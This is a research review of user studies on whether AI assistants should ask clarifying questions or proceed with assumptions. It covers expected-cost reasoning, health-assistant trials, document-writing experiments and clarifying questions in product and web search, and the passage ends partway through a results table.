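# When people want AI systems to ask and when they want them to proceed: the evidence from user studies

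## What can an assistant do when a request leaves something out?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as answering questions, drafting documents and, increasingly, acting for the user on websites and in files. Many requests are underspecified, meaning that they omit information that would change what counts as a good result. This is partly carelessness, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people also tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, even where an assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. Whether the assistant should then stop and ask depends partly on how much a question inconveniences users, how much a wrong guess harms them, and how they treat the answer afterwards. Researchers in human–computer interaction study this by watching people use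 assistants that ask and assistants that don't.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a hotel in Lisbon for two nights in May but gives no budget. The assistant can respond in four ways.

- It can put a clarifying question to the user, such as how much they want to spend per night, and wait for the answer.
- It can make a silent assumption. It picks a room at €140 and reports the choice without mentioning that it also picked the price range.
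- It can make a stated assumption: the same room, plus a line telling the user that it took €150 a night as the limit and can look again.
- It can offer options, say one room at €80, one at €140 and one at €260, and let the user choose.

When an assistant makes an assumption without saying so, the user can't tell whether it noticed the gap in the request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic at length and report their findings, sorts their responses into three categories: the agent asked, it stated an assumption and went ahead, or it showed no sign of recognising that the query was ambiguous. The third category would include both an agent that noticed a missing budget but didn't mention it and one that never noticed.

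Developers already instruct their models on when to use each response. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to look for missing information in the context or in trusted sources before asking, and then to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user wants popular colleges in Rochester, the document recommends answering for Rochester, New York, and noting that the user may have meant another Rochester. It marks only asking which city the user means as a mistake. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card to their husband, the assistant should first ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants" and there is no clue which team they follow, the recommended response is a question that names three teams.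 This response both asks for clarification and offers options, as many real interfaces do.

Two other kinds of interruption can look like clarifying questions, but both come after work has started. In a check-in, the agent pauses during a longer task to ask whether the plan still looks right, for example after choosing the hotel and the train but before moving on to restaurants. A permission prompt asks the user to approve one specific action, such as charging €280 to a card. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude separates requests for permission to use a tool (deleting a file, running a command) from clarifying questions, which Claude asks in multiple-choice form, one to four at a time with two to four options each. Both stop the work until the user replies, but they collect different information. A user can approve the €280 charge without telling the assistant how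 much they had hoped to spend.

### Why a question helps and why it costs something

The usual explanation of what a question does comes from research on human conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) start from the observation that a listener may not understand what a speaker says. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. By their account, he had not managed to ask his question until that exchange was over. They call this process grounding, in which two people work together until both believe that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for the purpose at hand.

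That standard depends on the purpose. A caller who asks for a telephone number repeats the digits back because one wrong digit ruins the call, but people don't repeat gossip word for word. Similarly, the vague hotel request may be adequate if the user only wants an idea of prices, but inadequate if the assistant is about to pay for a non-refundable room.

Clark and Brennan also hold that people look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a fitting reply, and don't simply wait for signs of trouble. This matters for the choice among the four responses because a clarifying question is only one way to ground a request. Stating an assumption is another. The line about €150 a night shows the user how the assistant read the request, and the user has to speak up only if the reading is wrong. When the assumption is silent, the user has to infer it from the room and the price. Language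 models seem to be weak at grounding. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that the models perform far fewer grounding acts than people do and tend to proceed as if both sides already understood each other.

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied pairs who had to agree on what they were referring to, and proposed that the two try to minimise their joint effort. It is often less work to offer a rough sentence and let the listener help fix it than to write one that nobody could misread. A short, vague request to an assistant can be sensible for the same reason, as long as clearing it up takes little effort.

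Answering an assistant's question can take effort. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding and note that they vary with the medium. A user who gets a typed question has to read it, work out what the assistant needs, compose a reply and type it. Answer buttons remove most of the typing but not the thinking. Switching turns also takes effort, more in writing than face to face. Clark and Brennan observe that people do more within each turn when switching is harder, which may be a reason for an assistant to put its questions together in one message. A user who has moved on to another task must also interrupt it to answer and resume it later. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) connects clarification by agents with earlier research on interruptions, in which both the timing of the interruption and the effort of recovering from it mattered.

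### The expected-cost rule

An assistant can in principle weigh the benefits of asking a question against the drawbacks. The idea is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the e-mail a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

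LookOut chose by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The simplest choice was between acting and doing nothing. If acting is better than doing nothing by *g* when the user wants the appointment, and worse by *h* when they don't, then acting is the better choice once the probability that they want it exceeds *h* / (*g* + *h*). When the user is deep in other work, an unwanted window does more harm, so *h* rises and the threshold rises with it. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so *g* rises and the threshold falls.

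An assistant can also ask. Asking is usually less harmful than an unwanted action and less valuable than a wanted action taken without asking. Horvitz therefore uses two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Users could set both thresholds. When LookOut could not work out a day and time from the message, it opened the relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user, on the principle that it is better to do less and get it right than to make a precise guess that someone must undo.

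LookOut had to guess whether the user wanted anything at all. With an underspecified request the user plainly wants something, and the doubt is about what. That leaves the upper threshold, between asking and acting, which becomes easy to use once everything is in units of cost. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *r* the cost of repairing a wrong guess, *c* the cost of the question, and *s* the share of wrong guesses that the answer would prevent. Going ahead costs *p* × *r* on average. Asking costs *c* for certain, plus whatever errors slip through anyway, (1 − *s*) × *p* × *r*. Asking is cheaper when *c* is less than *s* × *p* × *r*, so the expected-cost rule is to ask when

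chance of a wrong guess > cost of the question / (share of errors the answer prevents × cost of repair)

As an invented example, suppose the budget question takes the user 20 seconds and prevents 90% of wrong guesses. If a wrong hotel takes two minutes to put right, asking saves time only when the chance of a wrong guess is above 20 / (0.9 × 120), or 18.5%. An assistant that is 85% sure has a 15% chance of being wrong, so it should go ahead. If the repair takes 20 minutes, because the user has to ring the hotel and argue about a refund, the threshold drops to about 1.9% and the same assistant should ask. If the user can fix the mistake in under 22 seconds, the assistant shouldn't ask, however unsure it is.

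The same arithmetic limits how many questions are worth asking. If the chance of error starts at 30%, the 20-second question lowers it to 3%. A second question that is just as quick and effective would still save time on average if repair takes 20 minutes, but not if it takes two. The rule also gives a reason to state assumptions. If the line about €150 a night lets the user catch and correct a bad guess in 40 seconds (another invented figure) instead of two minutes, the chance of error needed to justify a question rises from 18.5% to about 56%. OpenAI's Rochester example fits that logic, since a user who meant Minnesota sees the mistake in the first line and loses almost nothing. But when the mistake could be a payment or a message to the wrong person, the document calls for the user to confirm.

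Many agent benchmarks use a simpler standard, under which a good agent asks whenever it lacks information it needs. This standard gives no weight to the downsides of asking.

Several recent language-model agents weigh the benefit of asking a question against the burden of asking it. The benefit is usually called the "value of information", meaning how much better the decision would be with the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh a question's expected benefit against the mental effort it requires from the user. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. They report that it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points on their utility scale where questions carried a high penalty. An agent called REVOIR, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information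 Reasoning* (2026), asks only when the value of asking, minus a penalty for the question, exceeds the value of acting at once.

These methods depend on identifying which missing information matters to the decision. If only one hotel in Lisbon has a room free, for example, the user's unknown budget may not alter the choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on this by posing each decision as an optimisation problem. A solver can then calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and that figure is used to judge whether a question is worth asking. Likewise, *p* in the expected-cost rule should count only wrong guesses that would leave the user with a worse result.

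The harder number to supply is *c*. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR bases *c* on a message's word count. It is 0 up to a set length, then rises linearly to 1 at twice that length. This is a workable stand-in, but it gives a blunt question about money the same *c* as an equally short one about dates, and people may not find the two equally bothersome.

Even a well-measured *c* in seconds would leave out annoyance. Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler, who makes an occasional suggestion and withdraws if the user is too busy to reply. He counted needless bother as a drawback, but irritation doesn't convert into seconds at a fixed rate, and a fourth question may annoy the user more than the first even if it takes no longer to answer. Control is left out too. Under the rule, a correct guess carries no penalty, yet someone who likes choosing their own hotel has lost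 something when the assistant chooses well for them. The rule is also based on the assumption that asking doesn't change the user's later behaviour, so a given error takes the same effort to repair whether or not the assistant asked first. But Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the response and more often accepted it unchanged, errors included. If a question makes an error less likely but also makes the user less likely to catch one, the calculation needs another term for the missed errors. Longer tasks are also a problem for the rule, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that Horvitz's model, designed for single decisions, does not extend to such tasks.

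### What the studies measure, and how

User studies measure these drawbacks in several ways. Satisfaction is a rating the participant gives after the task. Effort can be a rating of how demanding the exchange felt or a count of something visible, such as words typed. Reported trust is how much participants say they trust the assistant on a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do with its answer, above all whether they accept it unchanged. Task time runs from the request to a finished result, and whether it includes fixing mistakes makes a large difference to how slow asking appears.

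Clarifying questions can affect satisfaction, trust and reliance differently. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the questions raised satisfaction, the sense that the assistant had understood, and reliance, but did not change general trust. A questionnaire alone would have made the questions look like a success because it would have missed the increase in reliance. High reliance isn't necessarily bad, since it is sensible to accept a correct answer unchanged. Researchers need to know which answers are wrong to tell good reliance from bad, so Zheng and colleagues planted one broken requirement in two of the three responses each participant saw.

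Zhou and colleagues had 48 people work with both an agent that paused for confirmation along the way and one that asked for it only at the end. When each person tries both versions, differences between people largely cancel out (a slow reader is slow in both), and participants can say which version they prefer. But experience with one version also affects how people respond to the other. Someone who has just caught an agent's mistake may well read the next result more carefully than they would at home.

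Testing each assistant on a separate group avoids that carry-over. Zheng and colleagues gave 90 people an assistant that asked two questions before each response and another 90 an assistant that asked none, so nobody's checking could be influenced by comparing the two. This design needs more participants, because chance differences between the groups make the result less precise. Satisfaction scores are also harder to interpret when each participant has seen only one assistant.

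Surveys reach many people cheaply and can cover habits that no laboratory session would capture, but they record what people believe about themselves. Of the 180 participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 said that they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI. In the pilot for the same study, a different group of 21 people each evaluated one response that broke a stated requirement, and six identified the problem. This is a reason to be careful with self-reported checking, although it doesn't show that anyone misreported their habits, because the two groups answered different questions.

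Usage logs record what people do in their own work, with no experimenter setting the task. Horvitz used them on a small scale, having LookOut time how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tool themselves. The time increased with the length of the message, but not linearly. LookOut then used that pattern to delay its offers until a user was likely to be ready for them. Logs don't show why people behave as they do, so a ten-second pause looks the same whether the user was reading closely or talking to a colleague.

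## Are people more satisfied when the assistant asks first?

People are usually more satisfied when the assistant asks first, though often only slightly, and few studies have tested the effect of asking alone. Most of the assistants that people preferred also did something besides asking, such as showing a provisional answer alongside the questions, and several had extra training.

### Questions about people's own health

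The most detailed comparisons come from Google Research. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 163 people in the United States, each of whom brought a real health question. Health is a good subject for testing whether questions help, because people often don't know which details matter. Doctors learn to ask for those details, while a chatbot that never asks has only what the person typed.

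In one recorded conversation, a 40-year-old man asked only for the normal range of platelets (the blood cells that help with clotting). The assistant asked for his latest result, any symptoms, and any conditions or medicines that might affect the count. He gave the result, which was above the normal range, and skipped the rest. He didn't mention until his fourth reply that he took hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers platelet counts. If the assistant had just stated the normal range, he probably would never have mentioned that he was already being treated.

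In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions of a prototype during hour-long interviews. One version immediately listed possible causes, with its questions underneath. The researchers told the other to ask four to ten questions before it answered. Eight of the ten people preferred to answer questions first, even though those conversations took 4 to 16 turns, compared with 2 to 6 for the version that answered immediately. One man said it was more like talking to a doctor, and that he felt more confident in an assistant that asked for more information before it replied.

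So people with a symptom to explain will often wait for an answer. But both versions asked questions and differed in when they gave the answer, so the study can't show how either would have done against an assistant that didn't ask.

In the second study, eleven people, some of whom wanted advice on managing a known condition, used both an asking assistant and the ordinary model behind it. This time the asking assistant answered straight away and then asked. Six people preferred it, three preferred the ordinary model, and one had no preference. Those who chose the ordinary model generally felt that their question didn't need narrowing down and liked its comprehensive answers.

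Only one participant directly answered the asking assistant's questions, although nearly everyone had done so in the first study. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues attribute this largely to long replies in which the questions appeared in no consistent place.

They responded with a two-column layout that kept the conversation and clarifying questions on the left and showed the best answer so far on the right. In a third round of interviews with 12 people, six preferred this layout, four preferred a single column, and one had no preference. Supporters felt that separating the questions made the exchange more natural, while others found one column less confusing. Most people in the first study had been happy to wait for an answer, but when the researchers tried hiding the provisional answer until the user clicked on it, all the participants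 wanted it visible.

### The comparison with 130 people

Only the fourth study supports general claims about satisfaction. Sayres and colleagues recruited 130 adults, none of them health professionals, and had each use two assistants in random order for at least three minutes apiece. One was the finished version of the assistant that asks questions, called the Wayfinding AI, in its two-column layout. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with no extra tuning or instructions. Participants brought their own questions on any health topic except mental health. They rated each assistant on six dimensions after using it and compared the two directly at the end.

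| What participants judged | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Asking assistant higher | Asking assistant preferred |
| Relevance of the questions asked | Asking assistant higher | Asking assistant preferred |
| Tailoring to their situation | Asking assistant higher | Asking assistant preferred |
| Understanding of their goal | Asking assistant higher | Asking assistant preferred |
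| Efficiency in getting useful information | Asking assistant higher | Neutral |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | Neutral |
| Help in achieving their goal | Not among the ratings | Neutral |
| Choice for a future topic | Not among the ratings | Neutral |

The assistant that asked first never did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its advantage on the relevance of its questions means little. Gemini asked no question in 90% of its first replies, so an assistant that asked was bound to do better on that measure. The results for helpfulness, tailoring and understanding are more informative. Sayres and colleagues also report that people preferred their assistant for efficiency, but that advantage appeared only when people rated the assistants separately and disappeared when they compared the two.

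The last row is the most surprising. People found the assistant that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to them, but they were no more inclined to choose it next time. The effort of answering may have cancelled out the benefit. Or perhaps people imagined a future topic that wouldn't need questions, since they weren't asked only about the kind of problem they had just discussed.

The type of health question seems to matter too. When people wanted to know the cause of a symptom, their conversations were longer with the asking assistant (about 5.0 turns on average) than with the ordinary model (3.3). For other health questions, conversations with the asking assistant were shorter (3.4 turns against 4.4), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A longer conversation isn't necessarily better, but the pattern fits the complaint from the second study that some questions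 don't need narrowing down. About 70% of participants' conversations with the asking assistant were about the cause of a symptom, where clarifying questions can help most.

Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that the two assistants differed in layout as well as behaviour and that their findings reflect both, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from asking. The difference in layout was substantial because the assistant that asked questions put a provisional answer next to them. Users didn't have to wait for an answer, and those who disliked the questions could ignore them and read the right-hand column. The study therefore provides little evidence about an assistant that withholds its answer until the user replies. In terms of the expected-cost rule, the design made *c*, the cost of a question, unusually small.

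The assistants differed in training too. The team developed the Wayfinding AI from the ordinary model using prompts and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for preferred behaviour), and revised it after each round of interviews. These changes may have affected the tone or content of its answers as well as its questions. The researchers also work for the company that built it. They hid the assistants' identities and randomised their order, which helps, but participants could see that one had an unusual layout.

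The participants had signed up to discuss a health problem with an AI and had agreed to spend several minutes on it, so they may have been more patient than someone typing the same question into a phone while waiting for a bus. The ratings also measure only what people thought of the conversations, not whether the medical information was correct. This could matter, because Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues in which telling language models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse on clinical problems.

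### Do the answers produce a better document?

In writing tasks, people can also compare two finished documents, one written with their answers to the assistant's questions and one without. Tix and Binsted tried this in a small pilot in January 2024, described in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*. Participants requested a short text, such as an e-mail or a letter, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, asked them three questions. It then wrote one version from the request alone and another from the request and the answers.

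Eight people went through the process 14 times in total and saw little or no improvement when the assistant used their answers. On a five-point scale, the version that used their answers scored 4.46 for how close it came to what they had hoped for, compared with 4.08 for the version that ignored them. The scores for usefulness were 3.77 and 3.69, and both versions scored 4.31 for overall quality. About half of the participants preferred the version that ignored their answers.

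Tix and Binsted's explanation is that the model clung to the answers. It often copied them into the document word for word and added little else, while the version based on the bare request contained ideas that some participants found useful. Participants also saw no point in questions about their name or organisation, which they could easily fill in afterwards. They didn't mind the process, though. They gave an average of 4.69 out of 5 to a statement that they would answer questions if doing so led to better results. (A researcher watched each session, in person or by video, which may have made people more polite.)

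For the full study in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) rewrote the prompts so that the questions would make people think and the documents would include more original ideas. The program now used GPT-3.5, the more capable GPT-4, or Google's Gemini Pro, chosen at random. Sixty-five people recruited through social media ads produced 71 pairs of documents. Their requests ranged from a letter to the parents of a school robotics club to a divorce letter for a cat.

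This time the answers helped. Participants preferred the version that used them in 41 cases, the version that didn't in 25, and neither in five. When Tix asked which document would be more useful as it stood, participants chose the version that used the answers in 40 cases and the other in 22, and were undecided in nine. The evidence on overall preference is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.028 suggests, because that value fits a one-sided test, which only looks for a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the 66 clear preferences gives a little over 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The usefulness result is below 0.05 on both tests.

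Participants could then request changes to either document, and in 36 cases they did. Afterwards they preferred the version with answers by 18 to 13, a difference that was no longer significant, and the two versions were almost level on usefulness, at 13 to 12. A few corrections may therefore improve usefulness as much as questions asked in advance. It is less clear that they remove the overall preference, because the share of clear preferences that went to the version with answers fell only from 62% to 58%, and any difference is harder to detect with half as many cases. The people who asked for changes were probably also the ones who still had something to fix.

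The benefit was largest with GPT-4, where it remained after the revisions. With the other two models, it was small or absent after revision. Tix concludes that better models make better use of the answers. If so, the models of 2026 might show a larger benefit. But they may also be better at guessing what people want from a short request, which would reduce the benefit.

Some of the preference could also come from a better prompt. Besides the extra information, the prompt for the version with answers included an instruction to meet the user's needs and include creative, original insights. The prompt for the other version had no such instruction. Participants could also recognise their own answers in one of the documents, and may have favoured it because they had just made the effort to write them.

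In the Tix survey, 84% of participants said they would be willing to answer the questions if that led to better results. This is weaker support for asking than it may seem, because the statement assumes the benefit, and few people would refuse a better result for three short answers. Responses to a blunter statement are more revealing. When asked whether answering had been annoying because they had already explained what they wanted, 59% disagreed, while a sizeable minority were neutral or agreed. The survey also missed anyone who gave up early. Of the 89 requests people entered, 14 ended before the study was complete, and some people may have left because of the questions.

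### Assistants that ask badly

In the studies described so far, the researchers had put some work into making the questions good. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model is simply told to ask more. In the study, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants. The first was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The second was the same model with instructions to ask follow-up and clarification questions. The third was CollabLLM, a version of the model that the researchers had trained on conversations with simulated users, rewarding it for how well the whole conversation turned out and not just for its next reply.

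Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM did best, raising satisfaction by 17.6% and cutting the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the plain model. Most people rated their documents as good with either model (91.4% with CollabLLM and 88.5% with the plain model), but the gap was wider for ratings of very good, at 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the plain model.

The model told to ask questions is the more interesting comparison because it differed from the plain model mainly in its instructions. It often asked unnecessary questions, and one user complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM's users finished 15.6% faster than people who had this version. Combined with CollabLLM's time saving over the plain model, this implies that telling the model to ask made the task take about 6% longer. But users' ratings of it rose over the conversation, while ratings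 of the plain model fell between the sixth and ninth turns. People may tire of an assistant that agrees with everything, which was one complaint about the plain model.

CollabLLM's success doesn't show that asking alone raises satisfaction. Its training also rewarded shorter conversations and replies that another language model judged engaging, and users praised its suggestions as well as its questions. The study design may also have favoured CollabLLM, which was built for long conversations, because everyone had to exchange at least eight turns with their assistant and couldn't stop after a good first draft.

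A later study with a similar design came closest to finding that people are less satisfied when the assistant asks first. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants based on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Of those who used the plain model, 80% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 72% of those who used the same model with instructions to help users explore what they wanted. Among those who used a version the researchers had trained for that purpose, 84% did.

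This is weak evidence against asking. If the 75 people were split evenly among the three assistants, the gap between 80% and 72% is only two people. The model with instructions also tended to offer concrete options instead of relying on questions alone. Still, the comments help explain the lower score. Some users liked being guided one step at a time and said it gave them ideas, but others felt the assistant wasted time before it started writing and followed instructions poorly.

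Kim and colleagues also argue that clarifying questions can fail because the user may not know the answer yet. Someone who asks for an essay with a "unique tone" might not know which tone they mean. They may need to read a draft that is too emotional, and perhaps another that is too distant, before they discover that they want something restrained but personal. This could explain part of the contrast with Google's health studies, where people could usually say whether a rash itched or which medicines they took. The quality of the question also matters. Zheng and colleagues cite research on web search in which good clarifying questions improved people's results and poor ones hindered them.

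### A better answer, or being asked?

A question can raise satisfaction by giving the assistant information that leads to a better answer. It can also raise satisfaction directly, because people feel that the assistant is paying attention or because the question makes them think. The difference matters to developers because, if only the information counts, an assistant that finds it in the user's calendar or earlier messages can skip the question without lowering satisfaction.

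Tix's comparison of documents is the best evidence on the value of the information people give when asked. Everyone in the study answered questions, so the experience of answering was the same for both documents, and people tended to prefer the one that used their answers. Apart from extra instructions in the prompt, the only difference was the use of those answers. Still, more than a third of the clear preferences went to the document written without the answers.

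People may also value the questions for their own sake. In Tix's closing survey, 64% agreed that the AI had seemed more engaged with their problem because it asked, and 74% said that answering had made them think about their request in new ways. One participant would have found the questions valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself", a benefit that can't come from a better AI-written document. But Tix had no group that went without questions, so these figures show what people thought of the process, not how much the questions added to their satisfaction.

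The other studies don't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting better answers. Zheng and colleagues found higher satisfaction among people who had answered questions, but only those people received recommendations that matched their stated preferences. Everyone else got a version chosen at random. In Google's comparison, the assistant that asked questions also had more information as the conversation went on, and people rated it higher for understanding their goal and tailoring its answers. Those ratings could reflect better answers, a sense of having been heard, or both.

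To separate the effect of being asked from the effect of the information in the answers, researchers could collect everyone's preferences on a form well before the task. The assistant would then ask questions of half the participants, and within each half it would use some people's preferences and ignore other people's. If, among the people whose preferences were ignored, those who had answered questions were more satisfied, the questions would be adding something besides information. That would also be a warning, because those people would be happier with an answer that was no better.

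## How many questions will people answer, and what do the questions cost them?

People will answer many questions if they can see that their answers are getting them closer to what they want. Most people in Google's first health study preferred the assistant that asked four to ten questions first. In product search experiments that let people continue as long as they liked, one search lasted 48 questions. Much of this research tested search systems older than today's assistants, so it is better evidence about people's patience than about the questions a current model would ask.

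### When people stop answering

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), participants chose an Amazon category they knew, read the description of a random product from it, and then searched for that product without being able to see the description. The system repeatedly asked whether some feature was relevant to the product, each time choosing the question that would come closest to halving the remaining possibilities. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products, and they could stop at any time.

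The researchers tested two versions of the system. The first always worked from the correct answer, even when the person made a mistake. Its 53 users answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, but a few long searches raised that average, and the median was seven. The second version used people's answers as given, including any mistakes. Its 48 users answered an average of 21 questions, with a median of 14.

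The second group probably answered more questions because the system didn't correct their mistakes and the product took longer to appear, not because they were more patient. When the system corrected mistakes, 77% of people said they stopped because they had found the product and 14% because they were tired of answering. When it didn't, only 38% stopped because they had found the product, while 34% were tired and 22% found the questions irrelevant. The share who thought the system was helpful also fell, from 84% to 66%. A high question count can therefore be a sign that the system is working poorly. Someone who stops after seven questions because they found the product might have been willing to answer more, while someone who answers 21 may have run out of patience several questions earlier.

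People's estimates of how many questions they would answer vary just as widely. About half the people in the version that corrected mistakes said they would answer six to ten. In *Learning to Ask* (2024), another product-search study, 26 crowd workers answered an average of nine questions per product but said they were willing to answer six. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), people answered an average of 15, and 71% said they would answer between 10 and 20. Perhaps people base their estimates partly on the session they just finished.

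All these figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Zou and colleagues paid experienced crowd workers to look for a product, and answering questions was the only way to find it. A real shopper who got bored could use an ordinary search box instead.

### Is there a right number?

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, varied the number of clarifying questions a chatbot asked to test whether more are better. They used two GPT-4 chatbots, one that answered immediately and one that first asked up to three, five or seven clarifying questions. Each of the 24 participants put three assigned questions from the forum Reddit to both chatbots, and eight people tried each limit. Some of the assigned questions were open-ended, such as whether any bad situation can be turned into a good one, while others needed only a plain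 answer, such as where to watch a television series.

| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended topics | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Topics with a plain answer | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |

Seven questions seemed to raise satisfaction on open-ended topics, and the difference from no questions was statistically significant (p = 0.041). But the score for seven questions comes from just 12 conversations, and the researchers made many comparisons. This group was the most satisfied but still leaned towards wanting fewer questions, rating the number at 3.75 on a scale from 1 (not enough) to 5 (too many). For topics with a plain answer, satisfaction was slightly lower whenever the chatbot asked anything. Huang and colleagues also had the transcripts judged by outside raters, who had no need of their own in the conversations.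 These raters saw no drastic difference in quality between the settings.

The participants' comments suggest that their tolerance for questions depended more on the topic than on any particular number. One wanted little back and forth on simple questions but appreciated it for in-depth topics or ones they knew little about. Another preferred the immediate answer when in a hurry. In pilot sessions, ten or more questions per topic tired people out and easily pushed the study past an hour and a half, but each person had several topics to cover.

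Research on surveys also suggests that length matters. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), the same AI interviewer conducted a shorter and a longer survey. Ratings given during the call were similar, but people who completed the shorter survey rated the experience better afterwards. Lei (2026), in *Dynamic Surveys*, warns that personalised follow-up questions can make a survey long enough to overwhelm people and lower the quality of their answers.

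None of these studies supports a fixed limit, though some designers have set one. An AI interviewer described in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) asks at most two follow-ups per question, because an earlier version sometimes probed too much. Its developers call this a conservative first step and did not test it against other limits. Anthropic's maximum of four clarifying questions applies to a single message, so it doesn't settle how many an assistant should ask over a whole task. The expected-cost rule doesn't give a fixed number either, since it depends on how much doubt is left after each answer.

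### When the answer is wrong

The rule also depends on people answering correctly. In the version of the product search that corrected mistakes, 73.1% of people's answers were right, 9.6% were "not sure" and 17.3% contradicted the product description. In the other version, 12.2% were wrong. The error rate in *Learning to Ask* was also 12%. Yet 98% of participants in the version that corrected mistakes said the questions were easy, so people often didn't realise their answers were wrong.

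A wrong answer wastes the effort of asking and can lead to a worse result than not asking. For example, an assistant might have guessed correctly that someone wanted a hotel near the station. If it asks about location instead, and the person misreads the question and picks the airport, it will book the wrong hotel.

The expected-cost rule needs another term to include this. Alongside the earlier *p* (chance of a wrong guess), *c* (cost of the question), *r* (cost of repair) and *s* (share of wrong guesses prevented), let *e* be the share of correct guesses that asking turns into mistakes. Asking now costs *c* + [(1 − *s*) × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*)] × *r*, while going ahead still costs *p* × *r*. Asking is cheaper when

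*p* > (*c* / *r* + *e*) / (*s* + *e*)

In the earlier example, a 20-second question prevented 90% of wrong guesses. If that holds only when the user answers correctly, and 73.1% of answers are right, *s* falls to about 66%. If the assistant also follows every wrong answer, *e* is 17.3%. The chance of error needed to justify the question then rises from 18.5% to about 41% when a mistake takes two minutes to repair, and from 1.9% to about 23% when it takes 20 minutes. With answers this unreliable, the threshold never falls below about 21%, however long the repair takes, so serious consequences alone don't justify a question that people often get wrong.

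This is close to a worst case, because a capable assistant could notice when an answer conflicts with the rest of the request. The error rate may also be unusually high. People were recalling a product they had only just read about, and they almost always answered a small set of questions wrong, perhaps because those questions were ambiguous. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, 1.5% of answers were wrong and 95% were right. With those figures, the thresholds are about 21% for a two-minute repair and 3.6% for a 20-minute one, not far above the original thresholds.

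Wrong answers are hard to spot from response time. In the product search, correct answers took 6.6 seconds on average and wrong ones 7.1, while people took 10.8 seconds to say they weren't sure. The error rate stayed roughly level as the questions went on, which is some evidence that tired people stop answering before they become careless.

### Good questions, bad questions and their order

The most detailed evidence on the effects of bad questions comes from web search. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues asked 89 people to look for information on the web and save any relevant pages. One group saw ordinary search results. The other group also saw a clarifying question above the results, with up to five clickable answers. A new question appeared each time they searched again or clicked an answer. Clicking an answer added it to the search, but people could ignore the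 question and go straight to the results.

Two experts wrote the questions because the researchers had no model that could reliably produce questions of different qualities. A high-quality question had to be very helpful for the task, clarify what the person wanted, and be fluent and grammatical. A mid-quality question fell short on some of these points but was still acceptable to ask, and anything worse was low quality. People in a pilot study rated the questions independently, and the researchers kept only those on which they and the experts agreed.

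One task was to plan a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. The low-quality question was what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, and none of the answers offered was useful. The mid-quality question was whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and one of the answers offered was "No, Bellevue in Washington". The high-quality question was which Bellevue they meant, with five to choose from, including the one in Washington.

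The researchers randomly assigned sequences of these questions. Some sessions showed a question after every search, regardless of the question's quality, while others showed only questions of one quality.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Rated helpful | Correct pages saved | Session time | Correct pages per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 | 67 s | 1.7 |
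| Every time, including a low-quality one | 3.17 | 52% | 2.30 | 102 s | 1.3 |
| Every time, including a high-quality one | 3.32 | 62% | 2.47 | 109 s | 1.4 |
| Low-quality only | 3.00 | 22% | 2.17 | 69 s | 1.9 |
| Mid-quality only | 3.63 | 50% | 1.58 | 56 s | 1.7 |
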